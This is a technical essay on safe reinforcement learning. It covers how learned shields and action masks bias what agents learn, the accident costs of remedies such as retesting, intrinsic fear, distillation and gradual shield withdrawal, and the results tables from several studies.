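An agent in a real task seldom sees an exact score. It usually finds out only whether harm occurred, and one yes-or-no answer narrows down the predictor's weights much less than the equation an exact score would give. Some sensors provide something closer to a score. The distance to an obstacle, for instance, indicates how close an action came to failing. Such measurements seem worth recording, because the predictor can learn from a near miss without an accident.

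Noise in the feedback matters even more. Reboul and colleagues point out that when feedback is deterministic, the agent never needs to repeat a known violation. But the feedback in the tally example is noisy. A single harm is weak evidence about an action with a 10% harm rate, so the agent would have to risk further harm to learn more.

In practice, permissibility is also rarely linear in a short list of known features. Zahavy and colleagues made a similar assumption about features learned by a neural network, but it held only approximately. If the last layer of such a network has 500 units, the bound of d mistakes allows up to 500 accidents even when the assumption holds exactly.

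Reboul and colleagues prove that when the agent must also learn how the environment works, the error from learning the mask adds to the error from learning everything else instead of multiplying it. This requires the error bounds of the algorithm that learns the environment to hold even when invalid actions cut episodes short, which they note its usual guarantees don't ensure. The theory also assumes that every episode starts afresh, so the agent survives all of its mistakes.

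### Shields that re-estimate their model during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests the feedback loop in environments where harm is random. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designer knows which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. As the agent trains with Q-learning, the program counts the outcomes and estimates a range for each probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it computes a new shield from those ranges. The shield is only partly learned because the designer supplies the possible outcomes.

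Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the worst case, 30%, and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the best case, 10%, and permits it. The robust shield therefore blocks actions the agent has barely tried, just as it blocks actions known to be dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues observed that this can close off large parts of the environment that are safe, and that more training doesn't necessarily reopen them.

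The agent therefore also explores beyond the shield. On 5% of steps, it picks at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks. Other agents, trained for comparison, explored only among permitted actions. These agents eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some environments that route was good enough, so the reward hardly changed. In two others, antlion and gravity, the restricted agents missed better routes. In antlion, an ant has to get past a predator and may slip towards it. In gravity, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in.

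Exploring beyond the shield did not remove the bias. In the gravity environment, the agent with the learned shield earned an average reward of 8.27, and its final policy was unsafe in 3.9% of episodes. An agent with a shield computed from the true probabilities earned 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes. The agent with the learned shield was about as safe but earned less than half the reward. An agent with no shield earned 30.35 and was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes.

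The results also depended on how often the program updated the shield. The table shows the average reward over 100 runs, followed by the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy. All of these agents explored beyond the shield. In the aircraft environment, the agent must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random, and in the sinkholes environment it must reach goals without falling into holes.

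| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32 / 0.0% | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

In a fifth environment, where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more profitable risky one, the interval made no difference.

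Frequent updates made the final policy less safe in the aircraft and antlion environments. One plausible reason is that the first updates relied on few records, so the shield kept the agent on whichever route had been measured. But this can't fully explain the effect of frequent updates, because they raised the reward in sinkholes and made the agent safer in gravity. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single update interval is best.

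The aircraft results show that one-sided labels can make an agent less safe as well as less successful. Suppose a familiar route has a true risk of 8%, and many trips have narrowed the estimate to 6–10%. An unfamiliar route has a true risk of 2%, but after a few trips the estimate is still 0–30%. A robust shield compares the upper bounds, 10% and 30%, and keeps the agent on the more dangerous route. Brorholt and colleagues describe this pattern in the aircraft environment, where the shield kept agents on an imperfect route that looked safe mainly because they had flown it so often.

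Letting an agent try actions that its shield would block can be dangerous when harm is immediate. If an agent has four actions, one of them fatal, and picks at random from all four on 5% of its steps, it takes the fatal action on 1.25% of steps. It therefore dies within 20 steps in 22% of episodes, even if the shield blocks the fatal action on all the remaining steps.

### What the remedies cost in accidents

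Some proposed remedies reuse or import unsafe examples, which causes no new accidents during training. Others make the agent try doubtful actions, and only these can use the agent's own experience to correct the predictor when it wrongly blocks an action.

#### Balanced sampling and separate buffers

Balanced sampling, which Ardon and colleagues used to counter class imbalance, does not reduce safety, but it adds no information. If the agent has recorded ten accidents, the predictor still has only those ten to learn from, even if each is drawn 99 times as often. Actions the agent never tried remain unlabelled, so balancing cannot undo a self-confirming block.

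*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis et al.) weights the predictor's errors by how much they would change the policy, measured by comparing the policy's action probabilities under the exact and predicted masks. This improved performance when the learned mask replaced the exact one. But the weights require an exact mask during training, which a predictor of harm doesn't have. They also seem poorly suited to safety, because an action that the policy rarely chooses gets little weight even if it would be fatal.

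Keeping unsafe records permanently in a separate buffer prevents the predictor from forgetting them, without causing any more accidents. An ordinary replay buffer discards its oldest transitions, and a well-trained agent produces few new accidents to replace them. In Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment, catastrophic frames fell to about one in 100,000, so a buffer of the latest million frames would hold about ten. A predictor trained on that buffer could gradually forget how to recognise danger, as the penalised Atari agent did.

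The drawback of a separate buffer is that it also makes old mistakes permanent. If an accident was bad luck, the predictor keeps training on it as evidence against the action, and blocking the action prevents the agent from collecting evidence in its favour. The buffer should therefore also keep harmless tries of the same actions. For a safety critic, old records can also reflect what a less careful policy did after the action. A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that isolates the effect of a separate buffer.

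#### Offline and simulated data

Unsafe examples can also come from settings where the harm is tolerable. Recovery RL steered the agent into obstacles before training, and Theile and colleagues generated dangerous states and labeled them with an exact check. Such data can cover actions that the predictor would later block, without causing accidents while the agent learns. However, collecting it on a physical robot still involves real collisions, and labels from a simulator are only as accurate as the simulator.

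Recordings without failures create a different bias. *Efficient Learning of High Level Plans from Play* (2023) learns which actions are possible in each state from recorded play, without validity labels, and uses the result as a hard mask. This works if people tried most of the useful actions. But the recordings alone can't show whether an action is missing because it was impossible, because it was dangerous, or because nobody thought of it. A mask learned this way tends to block all three, which is cautious but also rules out safe, possible actions that are missing from the recordings.

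If the designer has an exact model, the program can widen the permitted set without trying new actions, because the model supplies the labels that a learned predictor would have to get by trying them. Heck and colleagues start with a cautious shield and add actions from a log of situations the agent has met. Their shield becomes steadily more permissive while always keeping the total risk within the limit. The main weakness is that a permissive shield may need a very large log.

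#### Uncertainty estimates

An uncertainty estimate separates actions that are probably harmful from actions whose risk is not yet known, which a single risk score cannot do. It doesn't determine whether the program should permit or block the unknown actions, and either default has drawbacks.

In the tally example, a crude way to allow for uncertainty is to block no action until the agent has tried it 20 times. This reduces the chance that the predictor ever blocks the acceptable action from 44% to about 12%. But an action that causes harm half the time will cause ten accidents on average before the predictor can block it, whereas under the original rule the predictor would usually have blocked it after one.

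More refined methods involve the same trade-off. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes one algorithm that uses confidence bounds to decide when to accept an item and another that uses a regression model. For both, the average excess loss per decision provably shrinks towards zero, but this guarantee does not limit the number of accidents along the way. The paper tests them on choosing between language models to balance cost against accuracy, where a bad choice wastes some money or gives a poor answer.

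Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually tightening it. This would collect labels early, before wrong blocks become entrenched, but it would also concentrate accidents in the period when the agent proposes the most dangerous actions. The approach therefore makes sense in a simulator, but much less sense on a physical robot.

#### Deliberate retesting

The agent can learn from its own experience that a blocked action is harmless only if the program retests that action. Ardon and colleagues ignored their mask at random for this reason, and they note that the rate of ignoring it can change as the classifier improves. If the program retests a share q of N blocked proposals, and a share h of those retested would cause harm, the expected number of accidents is q·h·N. With 100,000 blocked proposals, half of them harmful, retesting 1% causes an expected 500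 accidents.

An engineer can plan retests more carefully. Suppose a blocked action has a harm rate of either 10% or 30%, and the engineer wants to know which. The program tries the action 30 times and unblocks it if at most five tries cause harm. If the rate is 10%, this test wrongly keeps the action blocked about 7% of the time. If the rate is 30%, it wrongly unblocks the action about 8% of the time. The test causes three accidents on average in the first case and nine in the second.

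Testing a less risky action takes more tries, so it causes about as many accidents. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3% with similar confidence takes about 3,000 tries, which again cause an average of three accidents at the lower rate or nine at the higher. If even one accident is unacceptable, the agent cannot determine the rate by trying the action, and the evidence has to come from a simulator, a slowed-down trial or a person.

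*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) shows how a person could supply feedback that the predictor would otherwise miss. A classifier predicts whether a heuristic disagrees with an expert, and receives the expert's answer only when it predicts disagreement. To find the classifier's hidden errors, an apple-tasting algorithm by Helmbold and colleagues also queries the expert on a random sample of cases where the classifier predicted agreement. The algorithm counts errors separately for each of the heuristic's actions, since some actions are much more common than others, and queries more often when the imbalance is large.

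A permissibility predictor could use the same scheme by sending a random sample of the actions it blocks to a reviewer, who labels them without letting the agent carry them out. Each check takes the reviewer's time but doesn't risk an accident. The method works only for dangers that a person can recognise in advance, so it doesn't help with an action that causes harm 10% of the time for reasons nobody can see.

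## What does the agent fail to learn when its bad actions are blocked?

An agent learns what an action does by taking it. If a predictor blocks an action throughout training, the agent gets no evidence about the consequences, and its own estimate of the action's value remains a guess. The guess can do harm only if the predictor misses the action or someone switches the predictor off. An agent that trains without a predictor gets the evidence, but once it learns to avoid a danger, it stops encountering it and may forget it.

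### Values that rest on no evidence

Suppose the car in the lane task earns a reward for progress and trains with a mask that blocks every right turn near the right edge. It tries right turns only in the middle of the road, where they are worth about 9. Near the edge, going straight is worth 8 and turning left 7. The network has no data on right turns there, but it probably values them at close to 9 because it gives similar states similar values. The car goes straight while the mask is on, but if the mask is removed, it turns right and leaves the road.

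Replacing blocked actions can give the agent misleading evidence instead of none. If the program records the agent's proposed actions, each proposal appears to earn its replacement's reward. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) call this "action aliasing" in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They trained teams of simulated robots to cross an arena behind an exact filter, which made the smallest correction that kept the robots apart. One learning algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), which shifts the policy towards actions that its value network rates highly. After they removed the filter, a team of three robots trained with SAC collided in 98.3% of episodes.

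*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a milder case in a two-player version of the game *Snake*. An exact shield computed the risk of collision over the next moves and blocked risky turns. The table shows wins in 1,000 games after training.

| Training | Played without the shield | Played with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

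When the shield was removed, the agent that had trained with it performed worst of the three. This fits the suspicion of Politowicz and colleagues that their agent used a shield as a "crutch". Penalising blocked actions closed a little less than half of the gap. The paper's tentative explanation is that the penalty falls on moves that might lead to a collision later, which makes the reason for it harder to learn than it would be for an actual crash. The drop in performance varies a lot between tasks. Huang and Ontañón's agent kept most of its return on their smallest map when the mask was removed.

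An agent that hasn't learned to avoid dangerous actions is also less safe while a learned predictor is still running, because the predictor can miss some of them. Suppose it misses 1% of dangerous proposals. An agent that proposes a dangerous action on half of its steps will have an accident on 0.5% of its steps. If it proposed one on only 1% of its steps, it would have an accident on 0.01% of them, fifty times less often.

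### The forgetting cycle

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how an agent can forget about danger when nothing blocks its actions. The agent crashes, learns to avoid crashing, and then trains mostly on safe states. A table of values would keep its entries for the dangerous states, but every update to a neural network changes parameters that all states share, so the values of states missing from the data drift. Eventually the agent returns to the dangerous states and has to crash again to relearn to avoid them.

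Even an agent that keeps every record trains on its crashes less and less often once it stops crashing. Suppose it crashes 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and never again. Crashes make up 1% of the records at that point but only 0.001% after 10 million steps, when a random batch of 32 records contains one only about once in 3,000 updates.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the cycle with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn moves the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and the reward equals the position. A player who goes past either end falls off. A good policy climbs to a point short of the top edge and turns back. A deep Q-network soon learned this, but with further training it began to always move right, which takes a player from the middle of the slope over the edge in about 50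 turns. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, the network eventually failed at a constant rate. The penalised Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues, which kept causing catastrophes after it had mastered the game, seems to have had the same problem.

### Intrinsic fear

The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose is a second network, the fear model F(s), which estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. When a catastrophe occurs, the program puts the last k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on batches drawn half from each buffer, so dangerous states never become rare in its data. The program then subtracts the model's output, multiplied by a fear factor λ, from the usual Q-learning target:

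target = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′)

In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and the reward per step was at most 1, so a fear model output of 0.9 lowered the target by 36. The fear model is a learned predictor, but it scores states rather than actions and does not block any actions.

With the fear model, every agent stopped falling off the slope within 14 runs. Agents also did far better in CartPole. Lipton and colleagues then tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent scored more and died less. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the plain network never scored, while the agent with the fear model learned quickly. The Freeway result shows faster learning rather than less forgetting, since the plain network had no good policy to forget.

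They also tried a simpler fix, showing catastrophes to the Q-network more often, but it didn't improve results. They concluded that the agent needs a warning about the states leading up to a catastrophe.

A literature search in December 2026 found no outside critique of intrinsic fear, but the paper's results show several weaknesses. In Seaquest, the agent scored more but died about as often as before, possibly because it was giving up lives to score points. The method is sensitive to k, the length of the warning. Some CartPole runs with a small k failed because the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole, and Lipton and colleagues had to raise k to 20. The fear model also has nothing to learn from until some catastrophes have happened.

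The theoretical guarantee is also limited. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, using a perfect fear model lowers average reward by at most λε. With λ = 40, this bound is informative only if ε is below 2.5%. Their own motivating example probably violates this condition. A robot barber gets better feedback for a closer shave, but going slightly closer than the best shave causes injury, so the best policy constantly works close to danger.

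Later work also uses memories of danger. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) uses a penalty modeled on biological fear, with its strength set by memories of past interactions. *FAITH* (2026) keeps old unsafe and near-unsafe transitions so that its learned safety critic and filter don't forget them as the policy changes.

### How training without a mask suppresses useful actions

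Training without a mask can also lower the probability of useful actions in states the agent has never reached, as happened with the "descend" action in the dungeon game Craftax. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* derives this effect from the policy-gradient update.

Suppose the policy's score for action a in state s is φ(s)·w_a. Here φ(s) is the network's summary of the state, which all actions share, and w_a is a list of weights for that action. With learning rate η, the average update is

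Δw_a = η E[π(a|s) A(s,a) φ(s)]

where E averages over the visited states and A(s,a) is how much better the action is than the policy's average. If the action is invalid in every visited state, and some valid action would have been better, A is negative. Each update then moves w_a away from the features of the visited states. In a state s* that the agent has not reached, the score falls by

κ = η φ(s*)·E[π(a|s) |A(s,a)| φ(s)]

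This is positive whenever the features of s* overlap with the formula's weighted average of the visited features. For example, suppose every corridor has the features (1, 0) and the staircase has (0.8, 0.6). Updates that lower the score of "descend" by 5 in the corridors then also lower it by 4 on the staircase.

The last step converts scores into probabilities. In any state, the advantages weighted by the policy's probabilities add up to zero, so the changes in the scores of all n actions also add up to zero. Because the exponential function is convex, the softmax denominator then can't fall below its starting value. The probability of the action in s* is therefore at most e^(−K)/n, the bound given earlier, where K is the sum of the drops κ. With K = 4 and Craftax's 43 actions, that probability falls from 2.3% to at most 0.04%, and the agent would spend more than 2,000 turns on the staircase,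 on average, before descending.

Many programs add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out. In theory, this stops the decline at exp(−r_max/(β(1−γ))), where r_max is the largest reward and β is the size of the bonus. But with the settings for the paper's hybrid network (β = 0.002, γ = 0.999) and a largest reward of only 1, that floor is e^(−500,000), which is effectively zero.

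In the proof, the features φ are fixed, but a deep network keeps changing them, which allows the agent to recover. In Craftax, the probability of descending stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames, then rose again once the agent was reaching staircases often enough, so suppression mainly delayed the agent.

The same spread of avoidance from one state to others is useful when an action is dangerous everywhere, because the agent avoids it in new states without having to try it there. It is harmful when an action is bad in almost every state but essential in a few.

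### The feasibility classifier

An exact mask prevents suppression, but nothing in training then pushes the network to learn which states make an action valid. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the correlation between the network's internal features in states where an action was valid and in states where it was not. With the mask, the correlation stayed at about 0.8 or higher. Without it, the correlation for "descend" fell to about 0.3, which they regard as a by-product of the policy's collapse. When they removed the exact mask from agents trained with it, the average return in Craftax dropped to −0.9, the score an agent gets by losing nine health points and achieving nothing.

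The feasibility classifier adds one small output per action to the policy's network, giving the probability that the action is valid in the current state. The labels come from hand-written rules. For example, "descend" requires a staircase and eight dead monsters on the current floor. The classifier and the policy share most of their parameters, so learning to predict validity also changes the features the policy uses, and the correlation fell to about 0.4.

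The loss for one state is

L = −Σ_a w_a (1 − p_a)² log p_a

where p_a is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The squared factor makes easy cases nearly irrelevant: it is 0.25 at p_a = 0.5 and 0.0001 at p_a = 0.99. The weight w_a is proportional to

π(a|s) · |log π_exact(a|s) − log π_predicted(a|s)|

which compares the policy under the exact mask with the policy under the predicted one. If the classifier wrongly blocks two actions in the same state, one that the policy would choose 60% of the time and one it would choose 0.1% of the time, the first error gets 600 times the weight.

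The weighting made a large difference once the learned predictor replaced the exact mask. The table shows average returns in Craftax for agents that were all trained with the exact mask and then tested without it.

| Additional training | Feedforward network | Recurrent network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Classifier, all actions weighted equally | 13.7 | 27.5 | 21.2 |
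| Classifier, weighted by effect on the policy | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |

The hybrid agent scored 11% lower without the exact mask than with it. Zabounidis and colleagues report a loss of only 2% because they compare the hybrid agent with one that never had a mask.

Another experiment further weakens the case for masking, because the mask's main benefit was a faster start. An agent trained with the classifier but no mask caught up with the masked agent by 400 million of the billion frames, and its predictor was just as accurate. Once the exact mask was removed, the agent that had trained with it did no better than the unmasked agent.

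### Keeping the predictor running

At the end of training, an engineer can leave the predictor in place, teach its judgements to the agent, or withdraw it gradually.

Leaving the filter in place has the strongest theoretical support. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it could lead to a state where the agent can no longer be sure of staying safe. Such a filter allows every safe policy and no unsafe ones. The best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, is therefore the best safe policy. The agent's wrong guesses about blocked actions do no harm, because those actions never reach the environment.

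They tested the idea with imperfect, learned filters on a simulated car, in two tasks with five runs each. One filter used a learned estimate of whether an action was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of two standard algorithms without a filter. The other filter simulated the proposed action, followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came safely to a stop. There were no violations with this filter. With both filters, the final return was at least as high as that of the unfiltered agents.

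*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter, but notes that this is not a problem if the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same learned filter during and after training, because the policy learns strategies that the filter rarely has to override. In the *Snake* experiment, all the agents played about equally well with the shield on, regardless of how they had trained.

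Blocking bad actions has drawbacks because the predictor takes time to run and the agent depends on it. For 20 robots, Gadipudi and colleagues' exact filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, and needed every robot's position and proposed action. A policy that needed no filter took 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

### Teaching its judgements to the agent

Gadipudi and colleagues made two changes to training so that the policy would not need the filter. They replaced SAC with implicit Q-learning, which evaluates only recorded actions, in this case the corrected actions that the robots had executed. They also generated artificial states in which robots were about to collide, computed what the filter would do in each, and trained the policy to imitate it. This second step, called distillation, adds the near-collisions that the filter had kept out of the data, without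 requiring any robot to act in them.

The table shows the share of simulated episodes with a collision after the filter was removed. All policies were trained with three robots and four obstacles.

| Training | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7% |
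| Distillation alone | 0% | 2% |

Most of the performance came from distillation. Distillation alone was also the safest method with 16 robots, but only 92.6% of the robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% when implicit Q-learning was added. The policies also flew small physical drones, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

Gadipudi and colleagues prove that small imitation errors don't build up over time. Suppose the filter lets a robot approach an obstacle at no more than twice the remaining distance per second, and keeps a safety margin of 0.1 metres. A policy that always stays within 0.2 metres per second of the permitted speed will never hit the obstacle. The proof covers robots that set their speed directly. For robots that control their acceleration, like those in the table, an approximation error could use up most of the margin, so the evidence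 for them comes from the tests.

The teacher in these experiments was an exact filter. A learned predictor would pass its own mistakes on to the agent, and it would probably make more of them in artificial near-collisions, which may be unlike anything in its training data. An engineer could reduce the risk by teaching the agent and keeping the predictor as a backup.

### Withdrawing it gradually

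Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested removing the shield in six grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They computed an exact shield from a list of the possible transitions. After 1,000 episodes, they either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table shows violations during and after learning, averaged over the six worlds. There were 5,000 episodes in all, with at most one violation per episode.

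| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

Gradual withdrawal lets the agent experience a few violations while the shield still stops most of them. If the shield is active 90% of the time and the agent proposes a forbidden action on 5% of its steps, it carries one out on 0.5% of steps. But the comparison with the sudden switch-off isn't quite fair, because the agent whose shield was withdrawn gradually also had more training with some protection.

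Carr and colleagues recommend withdrawing the shield when it is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical. Withdrawal can't work without some violations, so it doesn't suit harms that must never happen. When the agent carries out a formerly blocked action, the result also provides a label that could correct a learned predictor's wrong blocks, but this causes as many accidents as deliberate retesting. If the agent keeps training after the predictor is removed, the forgetting cycle can begin, so it is safer to freeze the policy at removal.
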